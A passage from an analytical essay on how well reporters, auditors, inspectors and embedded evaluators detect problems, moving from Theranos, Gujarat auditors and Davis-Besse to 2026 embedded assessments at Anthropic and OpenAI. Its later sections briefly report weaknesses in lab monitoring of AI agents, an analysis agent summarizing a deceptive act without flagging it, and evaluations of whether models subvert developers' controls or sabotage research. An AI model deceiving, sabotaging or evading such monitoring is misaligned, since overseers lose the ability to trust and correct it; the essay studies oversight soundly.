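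Lewis replied that he saw the book as a letter to the jury. He expected the lawyers to tell two competing stories, and he wanted to give readers a fuller one and let them judge. The book contains plenty that damages Bankman-Fried. The bankruptcy also partly supported Lewis's view of the business, since the administrators eventually recovered enough to repay most customers what their accounts had been worth at the time of the collapse, helped by rising prices for assets that included a stake in Anthropic. But customers had never agreed to lend Alameda their money, so the recovery does not excuse taking it. The critics are more persuasive about Lewis's judgement of Bankman-Fried than about the facts he collected.

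### Starkman's two kinds of reporting

In *The Watchdog That Didn't Bark* (2014), the journalist Dean Starkman asked why the business press did not warn more clearly of the 2008 financial crisis. He distinguished access reporting, which covers what powerful people say, from accountability reporting, which covers what they do. Access reporters depend on executives and compete to be the first to publish those executives' plans. Accountability reporters work more slowly and rely on dissidents, former employees, victims and documents.

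Starkman's main evidence came from a study he had led for the *Columbia Journalism Review*. He and his colleagues collected about 730 articles that nine major business publications ran between 2000 and mid-2007, including work the publications had nominated. They found tough reporting on abusive mortgage lending in the early years and much less from 2004 to 2006, when the lending was at its worst. Starkman contrasted this with the work of Michael Hudson, who often wrote for small publications and exposed lenders by interviewing their former employees and reading court files.

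Other writers on business journalism have argued that the press gave many warnings, which the public and regulators ignored. Starkman's count cannot fully settle this, because his team had to decide which articles were tough enough. It also doesn't prove that dependence on executives caused the decline, because newspapers were cutting staff and regulators were bringing fewer cases that reporters could follow up.

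The distinction describes methods better than it describes people. McLean and Parloff wrote for the same magazine, and Parloff later publicly investigated his own mistake. Karen Hao's article on OpenAI combined both methods.

### How far fraud resembles weak safety culture

The frauds concerned questions with definite answers, such as whether Theranos's Edison device could run 200 tests and whether FTX had its customers' money. No single number can establish whether an AI lab takes danger seriously enough. A court could order a lab to reveal what its managers knew before a launch, but two well-informed people could read the same records and disagree about whether the managers should have waited.

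Fraud also usually depends on hiding the truth from most employees. At FTX, only a few people close to Bankman-Fried knew how much Alameda had taken, and many of the staff kept their own savings on the exchange. A reporter could have interviewed dozens of them and heard only sincere confidence. Theranos fits less well. Laboratory staff saw the Edison repeatedly fail its quality checks, and Carreyrou told Michigan Public that many employees over the years arguably knew the technology wasn't working, so a few interviews with the right people could expose the problem.

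People in a weak safety culture may not be hiding anything. The NASA engineers who came to accept damaged O-rings would have explained their reasoning openly. At a lab with a similar problem, an observer might find no evasive answers and no former employees with secrets. The observer would need a standard from outside the group to judge the lab by, such as what the lab said two years ago about the risks it would refuse to take.

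Still, one episode in the Theranos records would be revealing even at an honest company. Before Theranos launched in Walgreens stores in September 2013, scientists told Holmes that the devices were unreliable, and several resigned. According to the US government, she answered that she had made a promise to the customer and did not have much choice but to go ahead. She put a delivery date ahead of patients' safety, and an observer could have recognized this without knowing that she was also deceiving investors.

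These three cases also cannot show how often access misleads reporters, because they are a biased sample, famous for having gone wrong. People rarely re-examine a friendly profile of a company that turned out to be sound, and newspapers rarely announce that an investigation found nothing. A long record of accurate profiles would not show that visitors are good at detecting trouble either. If 1% of admired companies are frauds and visiting reporters never detect one, 99% of favourable profiles will still correctly describe the company as honest.

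Long access can produce a critical account. The film director Brian De Palma let Julie Salamon, a critic at *The Wall Street Journal*, follow the making of *The Bonfire of the Vanities*, an expensive film that failed when it came out in 1990. In *The Devil's Candy* (1991), Salamon described the production's mistakes in detail. She was present for the arguments about casting, locations and money, so she did not have to rely on what people remembered after the film failed. A film's failure is obvious within weeks of its release, but a lab can make careless decisions for years before anyone outside knows whether they mattered.

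## Experiments and counts on how observers are influenced

Cases such as Theranos have no comparison group, but some studies in other fields do. Researchers have counted how often hospital staff clean their hands with and without someone watching, changed who pays pollution auditors, and compared reporters who lived with soldiers to those who did not. None of this research took place at an AI lab, so its relevance depends on what caused each effect and whether the same cause exists at a lab.

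### Behaviour with and without an observer

Hospitals are a good place to measure the observer effect because staff must clean their hands at defined moments, and sensors can record whether they do so when no observer is present. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes a four-year study in the intensive care unit of a private hospital in São Paulo, where two rooms had electronic counters. In the study's second phase, human observers saw staff clean their hands on 64.7% of the occasions that called for it. When no observer was present, the electronic system recorded a rate of 40.3% across more than 26,000 occasions.

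Any difference in how people and machines count does not explain the gap, because the electronic system's own figure was 70.6% during the sessions with human observers and 30 percentage points lower when nobody was watching. A visitor would have concluded that staff missed about a third of the occasions, when they normally missed about 60%.

Some of the gap may come from timing. The electronic system ran day and night, while the observers may have come more often at better-staffed hours. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, a study of another intensive care unit, noted that sanitizer use varied over the day with how shifts were organized and staffed. Two rooms in one hospital are also a small sample. But the result does not seem to be a one-off, since *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, a review by a task force of specialists,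 cites a study in which adherence was three times as high under direct observation.

According to the review, the size of the effect depends on how many opportunities there are to observe, how low compliance was to begin with, and how easy it is to comply. The last factor is especially useful to someone visiting an AI lab. An engineer can easily fill in an incident form because a visitor is nearby, but few managers would postpone a launch for that reason.

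Better behaviour under observation does not always lead to better results. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* found no significant change in mortality around an accreditation survey, in which outside inspectors check a hospital against set standards. The paper attributes this largely to the standards' focus on processes and structures more than outcomes. Deaths also have many causes, so a small improvement would be hard to detect. An inspection of an AI lab could similarly improve the paperwork without making any model safer.

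### Whether the effect fades

The hand-hygiene review lists methods for reducing the observer effect, including habituation (staff get used to being watched), secret observation, and short sessions.

The effect can also take a while to appear. *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, a hospital trial, cites earlier research which found that hand cleaning tends to increase once observers have been on a ward for about 15 minutes, perhaps because staff need that long to work out what the observers are doing. The trial therefore limited each session to 15 minutes and gave observers a cover story. If both patterns hold elsewhere, a brief unannounced visit and a stay of several months should each give a more accurate picture of a lab than a one-day tour, which gives people enough time to notice the visitor but not enough to forget about them.

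An invented example shows how much a longer stay could help. Suppose an observer's presence makes staff follow a safety procedure 24 percentage points more often in the first week, and this effect halves every week. An observer who leaves after one week will overestimate normal compliance by 24 points. One who stays for eight weeks will overestimate it by about 6 points if they average all eight, and by less than 1 point if they leave out the first four.

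The rate at which the observer's effect fades in this example is a guess, and some behaviour may not return to normal. Staff can go back to skipping a checklist without thinking, but they choose what to say in a meeting, and may stay guarded for as long as they believe the observer's report could hurt them. A simple test for fading is to compare the first weeks of a stay with the last. If a lab seems to become steadily less careful during the visit, a fading observer effect is a likely reason.

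If staff are more careful because an evaluator is always watching, the effect may even be welcome, since that care protects people. However, the evaluator will learn less about what the lab would do unobserved.

### An experiment on who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor, so it can replace one who reports bad news. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement over two years at 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned about half of the factories at random to the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

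- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund. It was 45,000 rupees, or about $900, while factories under the old system reported paying 24,000 on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, typically within about ten days.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to these re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

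Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories that were under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. For suspended particulate matter, a common air pollutant, auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit, with 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The re-checks found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that narrow range. Auditors had apparently made up figures that were low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. Their prices also suggest this, since many charged less than it would have cost to take and analyse the samples.

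Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. The terms of the job heavily influenced whether auditors told the truth. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more violations at the factories in the new one, so the new system did not reduce false reports simply by attracting more honest auditors.

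Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from accurate reports. The regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

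The result for pollution is less secure than the one for honesty. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They thought these readings were probably genuine, because the same factories had long records of violations.

The trial cannot show which of the changes produced the effect, because every factory in the new system received the whole package and there were too few factories to test each part separately. The parts also depend on one another. An auditor who was paid more but never re-checked could still invent the numbers, and re-checked auditors would still gain customers from a reputation for leniency if they were not assigned at random. The bonuses are a partial exception, because they began only in the second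 year. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But the researchers did not introduce the bonuses at random, so something else that changed around the same time could have contributed.

Duflo and colleagues also warned that the benefits might shrink over a longer period, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with auditors.

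### Reporters who lived with soldiers

The Pentagon attached nearly 600 journalists to military units for the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The journalists ate and slept alongside soldiers and depended on them for protection. Critics worried that these embedded reporters would grow fond of the soldiers, and also that they would see only the soldiers' side of the war. These are different problems, because a reporter could be neutral about everything they saw and still miss most of what mattered.

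*Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2004) compared the tone of 291 articles from four large American newspapers, covering the first five days of ground operations in Iraq in 2003, Afghanistan in 2001 and the Gulf War in 1991. Raters scored each article's attitude to the military from 1 to 7. Articles by embedded reporters averaged 4.27, which is slightly favourable, while those by other reporters averaged 3.42, which is slightly unfavourable. The gap is about one standard deviation, which is large for a study of this kind. Embedded reporters also wrote much more about individual people and incidents, and less about the wider war.

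The raters were four members of the Defense Department's public affairs staff, who could tell from the articles which reporters were embedded. That could have affected their scores, although it is not obvious in which direction. The number of articles suggests that the comparison combined all three wars, so some of the gap might reflect differences between them, but the average tone of the coverage did not differ between wars. This is a little puzzling if embedding makes coverage more favourable, since far more reporters were embedded in 2003. Perhaps embedding mostly changed who wrote the favourable articles, and not how many there were.

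The same group repeated the analysis with 452 newspaper articles from the invasion and from November 2004, during the occupation. *A Comparison of Embedded and Nonembedded Print Coverage* (Haigh, Pfau and colleagues, 2006) again found that embedded reporters were more positive about the military and portrayed its members as more trustworthy. The second study makes a chance result less likely, but it used the same four newspapers and again relied on Defense Department raters, so it would share any bias in the method.

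Aday and colleagues (2005) found a smaller difference on television. According to a summary in Contexts' *Controlling the Media in Iraq*, 9% of embedded reporters adopted a supportive tone, compared with 5.6% of the others. The newspaper studies may have found a larger effect because they used a seven-point scale, which can detect mild warmth that a count of openly supportive reports would miss.

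The sociologist Andrew Lindner, who wrote the *Contexts* article, studied subjects and sources instead of tone. He and two assistants examined 742 articles by 156 print reporters who were in Iraq during the first six weeks of the war. Some reporters were embedded, others were based in Baghdad hotels, and others travelled independently. The table combines figures from the article with more detailed ones from Penn State's *Embedded reporting influences war coverage, study shows*.

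| Share of articles that | Embedded | Based in Baghdad | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a soldier as a source | 93% | 24% | 43% |
| Used an Iraqi civilian as a source | about 23% (estimate) | 75% | 73% |
| Covered combat | 46% | 35% | 46% |
| Covered civilian deaths | 12% | 50% | 30% |
| Told a human-interest story about soldiers | 37% | 0% | 1% |

The estimate, which is not Lindner's, follows from the 41% share for all articles and the 64% of reporters who were embedded. The same calculation closely reproduces the published totals for other topics.

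Embedded reporters covered combat as often as independent ones did, but someone who read only their articles would seldom have learned that Iraqi civilians were dying. Reporters in Baghdad had roughly the opposite bias, and in the first weeks many toured the city with official Iraqi escorts. The independent reporters gave the most balanced picture, but they needed vehicles and private guards, which mainly the richest news organizations could afford. Embedded reporters wrote 71% of the 186 articles that reached a front page.

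Lindner could not assign reporters at random, and newspapers differed greatly in whom they sent. Embedded reporters wrote all of *USA Today*'s articles in the sample, whereas independent reporters wrote 52% of those from *The New York Times*. One reader of *Contexts* objected that editors who wanted stories about soldiers may have chosen to embed their reporters. This probably explains some of the difference in coverage, but the rules must explain some too, because a reporter who cannot leave the unit will interview few civilians, whatever the editor wants. According to Lindner, military staff escorted embedded reporters at all times, could review their reports before release, and could dismiss them for any reason.

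### Who first exposes corporate fraud

Auditors and visiting reporters are only two of the groups that might discover wrongdoing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to find out who did so first in 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case. In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's own management or board brought the fraud to light. The main shares of those 152 were:

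- employees, 17%
- short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, 14.5%
- stock analysts, about 14%
- the media, 13%
- industry regulators, such as those for health care or energy, 13%
- auditors, 10.5%
- the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, 7%.

No group dominated. Auditors and the SEC, the two groups with an official duty to detect false accounts, together exposed less than a fifth of the cases. Giving more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements raised the media's share to 24%. Journalists have more to gain from exposing a famous company, and the study found that those who broke such stories were more likely than colleagues at the same publication to move to a better job.

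Auditors had a much weaker incentive. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of those who did not expose a client's fraud. This fits the evidence from Gujarat, although the American figures are not experimental. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, new standards gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and their share of detections rose from 6% to 24%. Auditors evidently could have found more fraud than they reported, or at least looked harder.

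Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Still, money seems to have encouraged employees to come forward. Under an American law, a person who reports fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such rewards are most common in health care, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. An employee of an AI lab who reports careless work that breaks no law could not expect such a reward.

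Employees exposed the most cases partly because there are so many of them, so their share is little guide to whether any particular employee who knows of a problem will speak. Their true share may also be higher, since Dyck and colleagues could not rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off a reporter. They credited whoever set events in motion, which for Enron meant the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* and not Sherron Watkins, the employee usually described as its whistleblower. Nearly all the cases ended in settlements, so some may have involved negligence or honest mistakes. The study also could not include undiscovered frauds, which might be the ones insiders hide best.

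### How much of this applies to AI labs

Lindner's finding probably applies most directly to AI labs, because it does not depend on anyone's feelings. A reporter whom a lab confines to two floors, or who meets mainly safety researchers, will have few chances to question the people who set launch dates. Readers of a profile can make a rough version of his count by noting how many of the people quoted work on safety, how many sell the product, and how many have left the company.

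The effect on tone may be weaker at a lab. Pfau and colleagues argued that danger makes people bond quickly, and a visitor to an office does not depend on the staff for survival. But a profile writer or an evaluator may spend months with the same people, while the newspaper study covered only the first five days of each war. It is reasonable to expect some added warmth, but not to assume the effect would be the same size as in Iraq.

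The Gujarat trial is the strongest evidence that changing an observer's incentives can change the report, because it was randomized. Its arrangement would be harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, dozens of audit firms, and a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. There are only a few frontier labs, and a more truthful report about one of them might bring no penalty. Pollution is also easier to measure twice than a company's priorities. A second team could still re-check parts of an evaluator's work, for instance by repeating a random sample of the safety tests or comparing a few incident reports with the original records. Central payment would address the funding concern in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, but the Gujarat results don't show that it would work without the re-checks.

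The hospital studies suggest a way to deal with the observer effect, because much of an AI lab's work passes through software that keeps logs, rather like the dispensers in São Paulo. Depending on the lab's systems, these logs may show when a test ran, who approved a release, how long staff took to answer a monitoring alert, and how often someone overrode a safeguard. An observer could ask for the records from the three months before the lab agreed to the visit and compare them with those from the visit. If staff used to take two days to answer an alert and now take two hours, the observer has measured the effect of being there and can treat two days as the usual response time.

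Logs do not record conversations in corridors or tests that nobody proposed. Staff who know that the company stores their messages may already be careful about what they type. The company also controls the records, so the observer should ask for everything from a fixed period and look for gaps.

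## Evaluators and inspectors who work on site

Embedded evaluators can read the logs, test results and internal documents that AI companies seldom show to reporters. For decades, nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have stationed inspectors inside the organizations they oversee, and these inspectors have legal powers that no evaluator at an AI lab has. Two failures show how on-site observers can miss a danger, or notice it and hesitate to act.

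### The inspectors at Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at the country's commercial nuclear plants. They have offices on site and can go almost anywhere. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, held back the high-pressure water.

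The leak had lasted for years and left visible signs. Rust clogged the filters on radiation monitors, so staff changed them far more often than usual, and boric acid kept fouling the air coolers. Photographs from 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that NRC staff had known about some of these signs without recognizing how serious they were. Engineers generally expected boric acid to dry out on the hot lid and do little harm. The NRC also considered Davis-Besse a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

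The inspectors had enough access to find the problem, but no strong reason to doubt the usual explanation. They also relied on information from the company, which later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the lid. An evaluator at an AI lab could make the same mistake with a monitoring alert that staff have dismissed 50 times. It would help to ask what else could cause the alert and when somebody last checked.

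The evidence of capture concerns officials at the NRC's headquarters. In late 2001 they drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of December, but then let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that they did so largely to save the owner money, but the NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion. If the inspector general was right, rotating the resident inspectors would not have helped, because the officials who allowed the delay did not work at the plant.

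### The New York Fed's examiners

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York places examiners inside the largest banks it supervises. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study why it had not done more to prevent the financial crisis. Employees told Beim that examiners deferred to the banks, and that colleagues softened findings until everyone could agree on them. One reported seeing regulatory capture take hold within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people willing to speak up.

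Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her supervisors pressed her to change this finding, and the New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, excerpts of which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published in 2014. In one, a senior examiner called a Goldman deal legal but shady, but he and his colleagues questioned the bank about it only mildly when they met.

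The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether she was right about Goldman. Journalists also chose which excerpts to publish. But the recordings don't depend on anyone's memory, and they fit what other employees had told Beim two years before she arrived.

Unlike the inspectors at Davis-Besse, these examiners seem to have recognized a problem and been reluctant to press it. Goldman could not have expelled them, because the law required it to admit them. Guaranteed access would therefore remove one reason for evaluators to defer to AI labs but leave others, such as wanting to stay on good terms with the people they rely on for information every day.

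### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

AI companies began admitting evaluators to their offices much more recently. METR says one of its employees spent three weeks in spring 2026 testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier lab's internal systems.

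METR found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. It described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, which is decent evidence that working inside helped. Anthropic received the full report, while the public got a short account. Readers could learn that the monitoring had gaps, but not whether an employee had ever suspected them or how managers responded, which would have revealed more about safety culture than the gaps themselves.

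The next stay followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and they worked there for six days in total. When the first set of transcripts was inadequate, they asked for a fuller one. They also questioned staff about how OpenAI had assembled the data. Both would have been harder for an investigator working from a fixed package of documents.

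The investigation still had serious limits. Charnock and colleagues explain that the investigators could not query the main model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI said it had also withdrawn the model from its own researchers. The records were so large that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR found that one of these agents had summarized a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

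The agreed scope covered one week of activity and a short list of questions, mainly about how the agents had behaved. A study of safety culture would also have covered whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed warnings beforehand and, if so, what happened next. OpenAI later dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR. Whatever the reason, his dismissal may make his successor more guarded.

### Promises of employee-like access

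On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators on an ongoing basis. Ough (2026) reported in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that they would get desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. They could publish key findings about risks, incidents, practices and their own access, without Anthropic's editorial control. Sam Altman pledged employee-level access the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, but xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind do not seem to have published any terms for evaluators.

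METR's team of six had begun work at Anthropic with employee-like access by mid-October. Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It said it had begun talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, all concerned with how models behave and how the company controls them:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice.
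- METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is analysing training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The table compares four arrangements whose terms are fairly well known.

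| | Access | Duration | Payment and costs | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Transcripts and staff, but not the main model | Six days | OpenAI supplied the AI tools for analysis | OpenAI could remove material | A public report within an agreed scope |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data, a private risk report and about 15 interviews | Eleven weeks, with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff | No payment, but free use of Anthropic's models | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | Main conclusions, and whether they depended on removed evidence |
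| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | Six people for four months | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports, with limits on using conversations with employees |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Six weeks from early December | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information | One report, with no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

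Apollo generally needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish what employees say, so OpenAI could confirm reassuring statements and decline to confirm awkward ones. But under terms that Mowshowitz quoted, Apollo is allowed to disclose when OpenAI refuses and explain how this limits its conclusions. If Apollo reports how many confirmations it requested and how many OpenAI refused, readers will at least know how heavily OpenAI filtered the interviews.

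Another restriction is that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay makes sense for a technical flaw that an attacker could exploit, but less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, which would not help an attacker.

### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's pledge

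OpenAI's November terms provide less access than an employee has. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. This is strong evidence because Transluce had little reason to belittle terms it had agreed to, especially as it hopes to return. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

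OpenAI described the arrangement more modestly than Altman had. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI offered assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Mowshowitz noted that the company did not mention Altman's pledge and presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. He thought it plausible that OpenAI had met the Accord, but feared that it was retreating from Altman's stronger promise.

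OpenAI can reasonably reply that a company needs to try out new security and legal procedures before it opens everything to evaluators. It called this a first phase and has told Transluce that it intends to arrange a more complete assessment in early 2027. Transluce will also send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so executives cannot keep them from the company's overseers.

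But the pilot may already be getting narrower. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had restricted its work, which could prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined. A similar list from Apollo would show whether OpenAI withheld a few sensitive items or most of what the evaluators needed.

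Anthropic should face the same test. METR's access there is closer to an employee's than Transluce's is at OpenAI, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But Amodei promised publication without editorial control, and Anthropic can still remove the evidence for a conclusion. Doing so may satisfy the wording of the pledge, which covered "key findings", but it could leave readers unable to check those findings.

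### What METR has learned about how Anthropic works

METR's most useful findings about organizational practice came from comparing employees' accounts and documents within Anthropic. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, interviewed key employees, and saw a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team.

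METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic discover that its staff had miscommunicated about training methods. Some of those methods might have made it harder to monitor a model's written reasoning, which researchers read for signs of bad intentions. METR could ask again and knew enough about training to see why the answers mattered, whereas a reporter might have had no reason to question one employee's confident answer.

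Miscommunication is common in any large organization, so this episode is weak evidence that Anthropic is careless. It would be more revealing to know how quickly the company corrected the misunderstanding and whether anyone had been afraid to mention it. METR also had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and said its methods would not hold up if a company tried to manipulate the review. METR learned all this without being embedded, so a long stay on site is not always necessary.

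METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and criticized the company for basing a judgement about this risk on a survey of 16 staff. Sixteen daily users might have known the model's abilities better than hundreds of their colleagues, but they were judging their employer's product, and some answers would have been much less convenient for Anthropic than others. The criticism is good evidence of how the company reached one important judgement, because readers can see what it relied on and decide whether that was enough.

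With Anthropic's next risk report, METR could compare what the company told the public with what it believed privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version, issued in August, said AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

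Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess but did not say how close that guess was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The omission is mildly unfavourable evidence about the company's candour, and an outsider could not have found it without the private version. Anthropic gave METR that version and let it publish the disagreement, which counts in the company's favour.

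METR's larger study that autumn shows how redaction can weaken such work. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though Bot Mutiny reported that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative.

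Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which could reflect concern about an AI race or a wish to protect its commercial lead. METR could tell readers that important evidence was missing and describe much of it in general terms. But it also said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Other specialists might interpret it differently, but they cannot examine the evidence itself.

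### Payment, friendships and the Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 set out five minimum conditions for credible embedded evaluations. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. Companies should admit several organizations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. They should have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. They should have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, and be able to talk candidly with staff one-to-one.

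OpenAI's choice of four assessors fits the call for varied expertise, and Transluce's direct channel to the board committee fits the condition on communication. But the ban on publishing results about internal models and the rule about employee conversations both go further than the redactions the Forum would accept. People from METR and Transluce signed the AI Evaluator Forum letter in a personal capacity, and their organizations have since accepted terms that fall short of it, perhaps because partial access seemed better than none. Each evaluator that accepts such terms makes it easier for a lab to offer the next one nothing better.

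Some assessors have financial or commercial ties that the Forum's conditions would restrict. In its letter, the Forum opposes evaluators having other significant business with the company or accepting payment that depends on the findings. Accenture sells services based on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic also pays it for the evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat auditor trial gives that preference some support. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's work at OpenAI looked much like a contractor's. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

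METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, but social ties can also make evaluators sympathetic to a lab. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. He argued that some of these ties would probably disqualify METR from examining Anthropic if it were held to the rules for accountants.

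Applying those rules strictly might exclude almost everyone with the necessary skills. Charnock and colleagues note that few organizations can do this work. It might be more practical to exclude individuals with close ties, publish any remaining ties, and have a second organization re-check some conclusions. Such ties have not stopped METR from publishing criticism of Anthropic, though readers cannot know what it would have written without them.

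### GovAI's design choices

Charnock and colleagues identify seven choices that a lab and its evaluators should settle before work begins. The table summarizes their recommendations.

| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models pursue the goals their developers intend |
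| How should they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents, with the company giving reasons for any refusal |
| How long should they stay? | Continuously where possible |
| When should assessments take place? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | Agreed rules on access, security, independence and legal protection |
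| What should they publish? | Detailed reports at least every three months, with narrow redactions |
| What if they find something serious? | A named senior employee must respond, and unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body |

The recommendation about refusals would be especially useful for studying safety culture. If a company must explain every refusal, evaluators can see whether it gives the same reason for similar requests. A lab that shares sensitive model data but withholds minutes from a launch meeting would need to justify the difference.

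The paper also proposes that companies publish which recommendations they will adopt and then report on their progress. This would create a record of how managers respond to bad news. Apollo Research warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. After a year of quarterly reports, an outsider could count how many serious recommendations a lab had completed and how long each took.

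The paper also suggests that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings appear, which would undermine much of this. In an invented example, a strong lab gets a good review 80% of the time and a weak lab 30%. A good review then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 and raises the probability that the lab is strong from 50% to 73%. If a lab can commission three independent reviews and quietly abandon any it dislikes, it can show at least one good review 99% of the time if it is strong and 66% if it is weak. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5, and the probability rises only to 60%.

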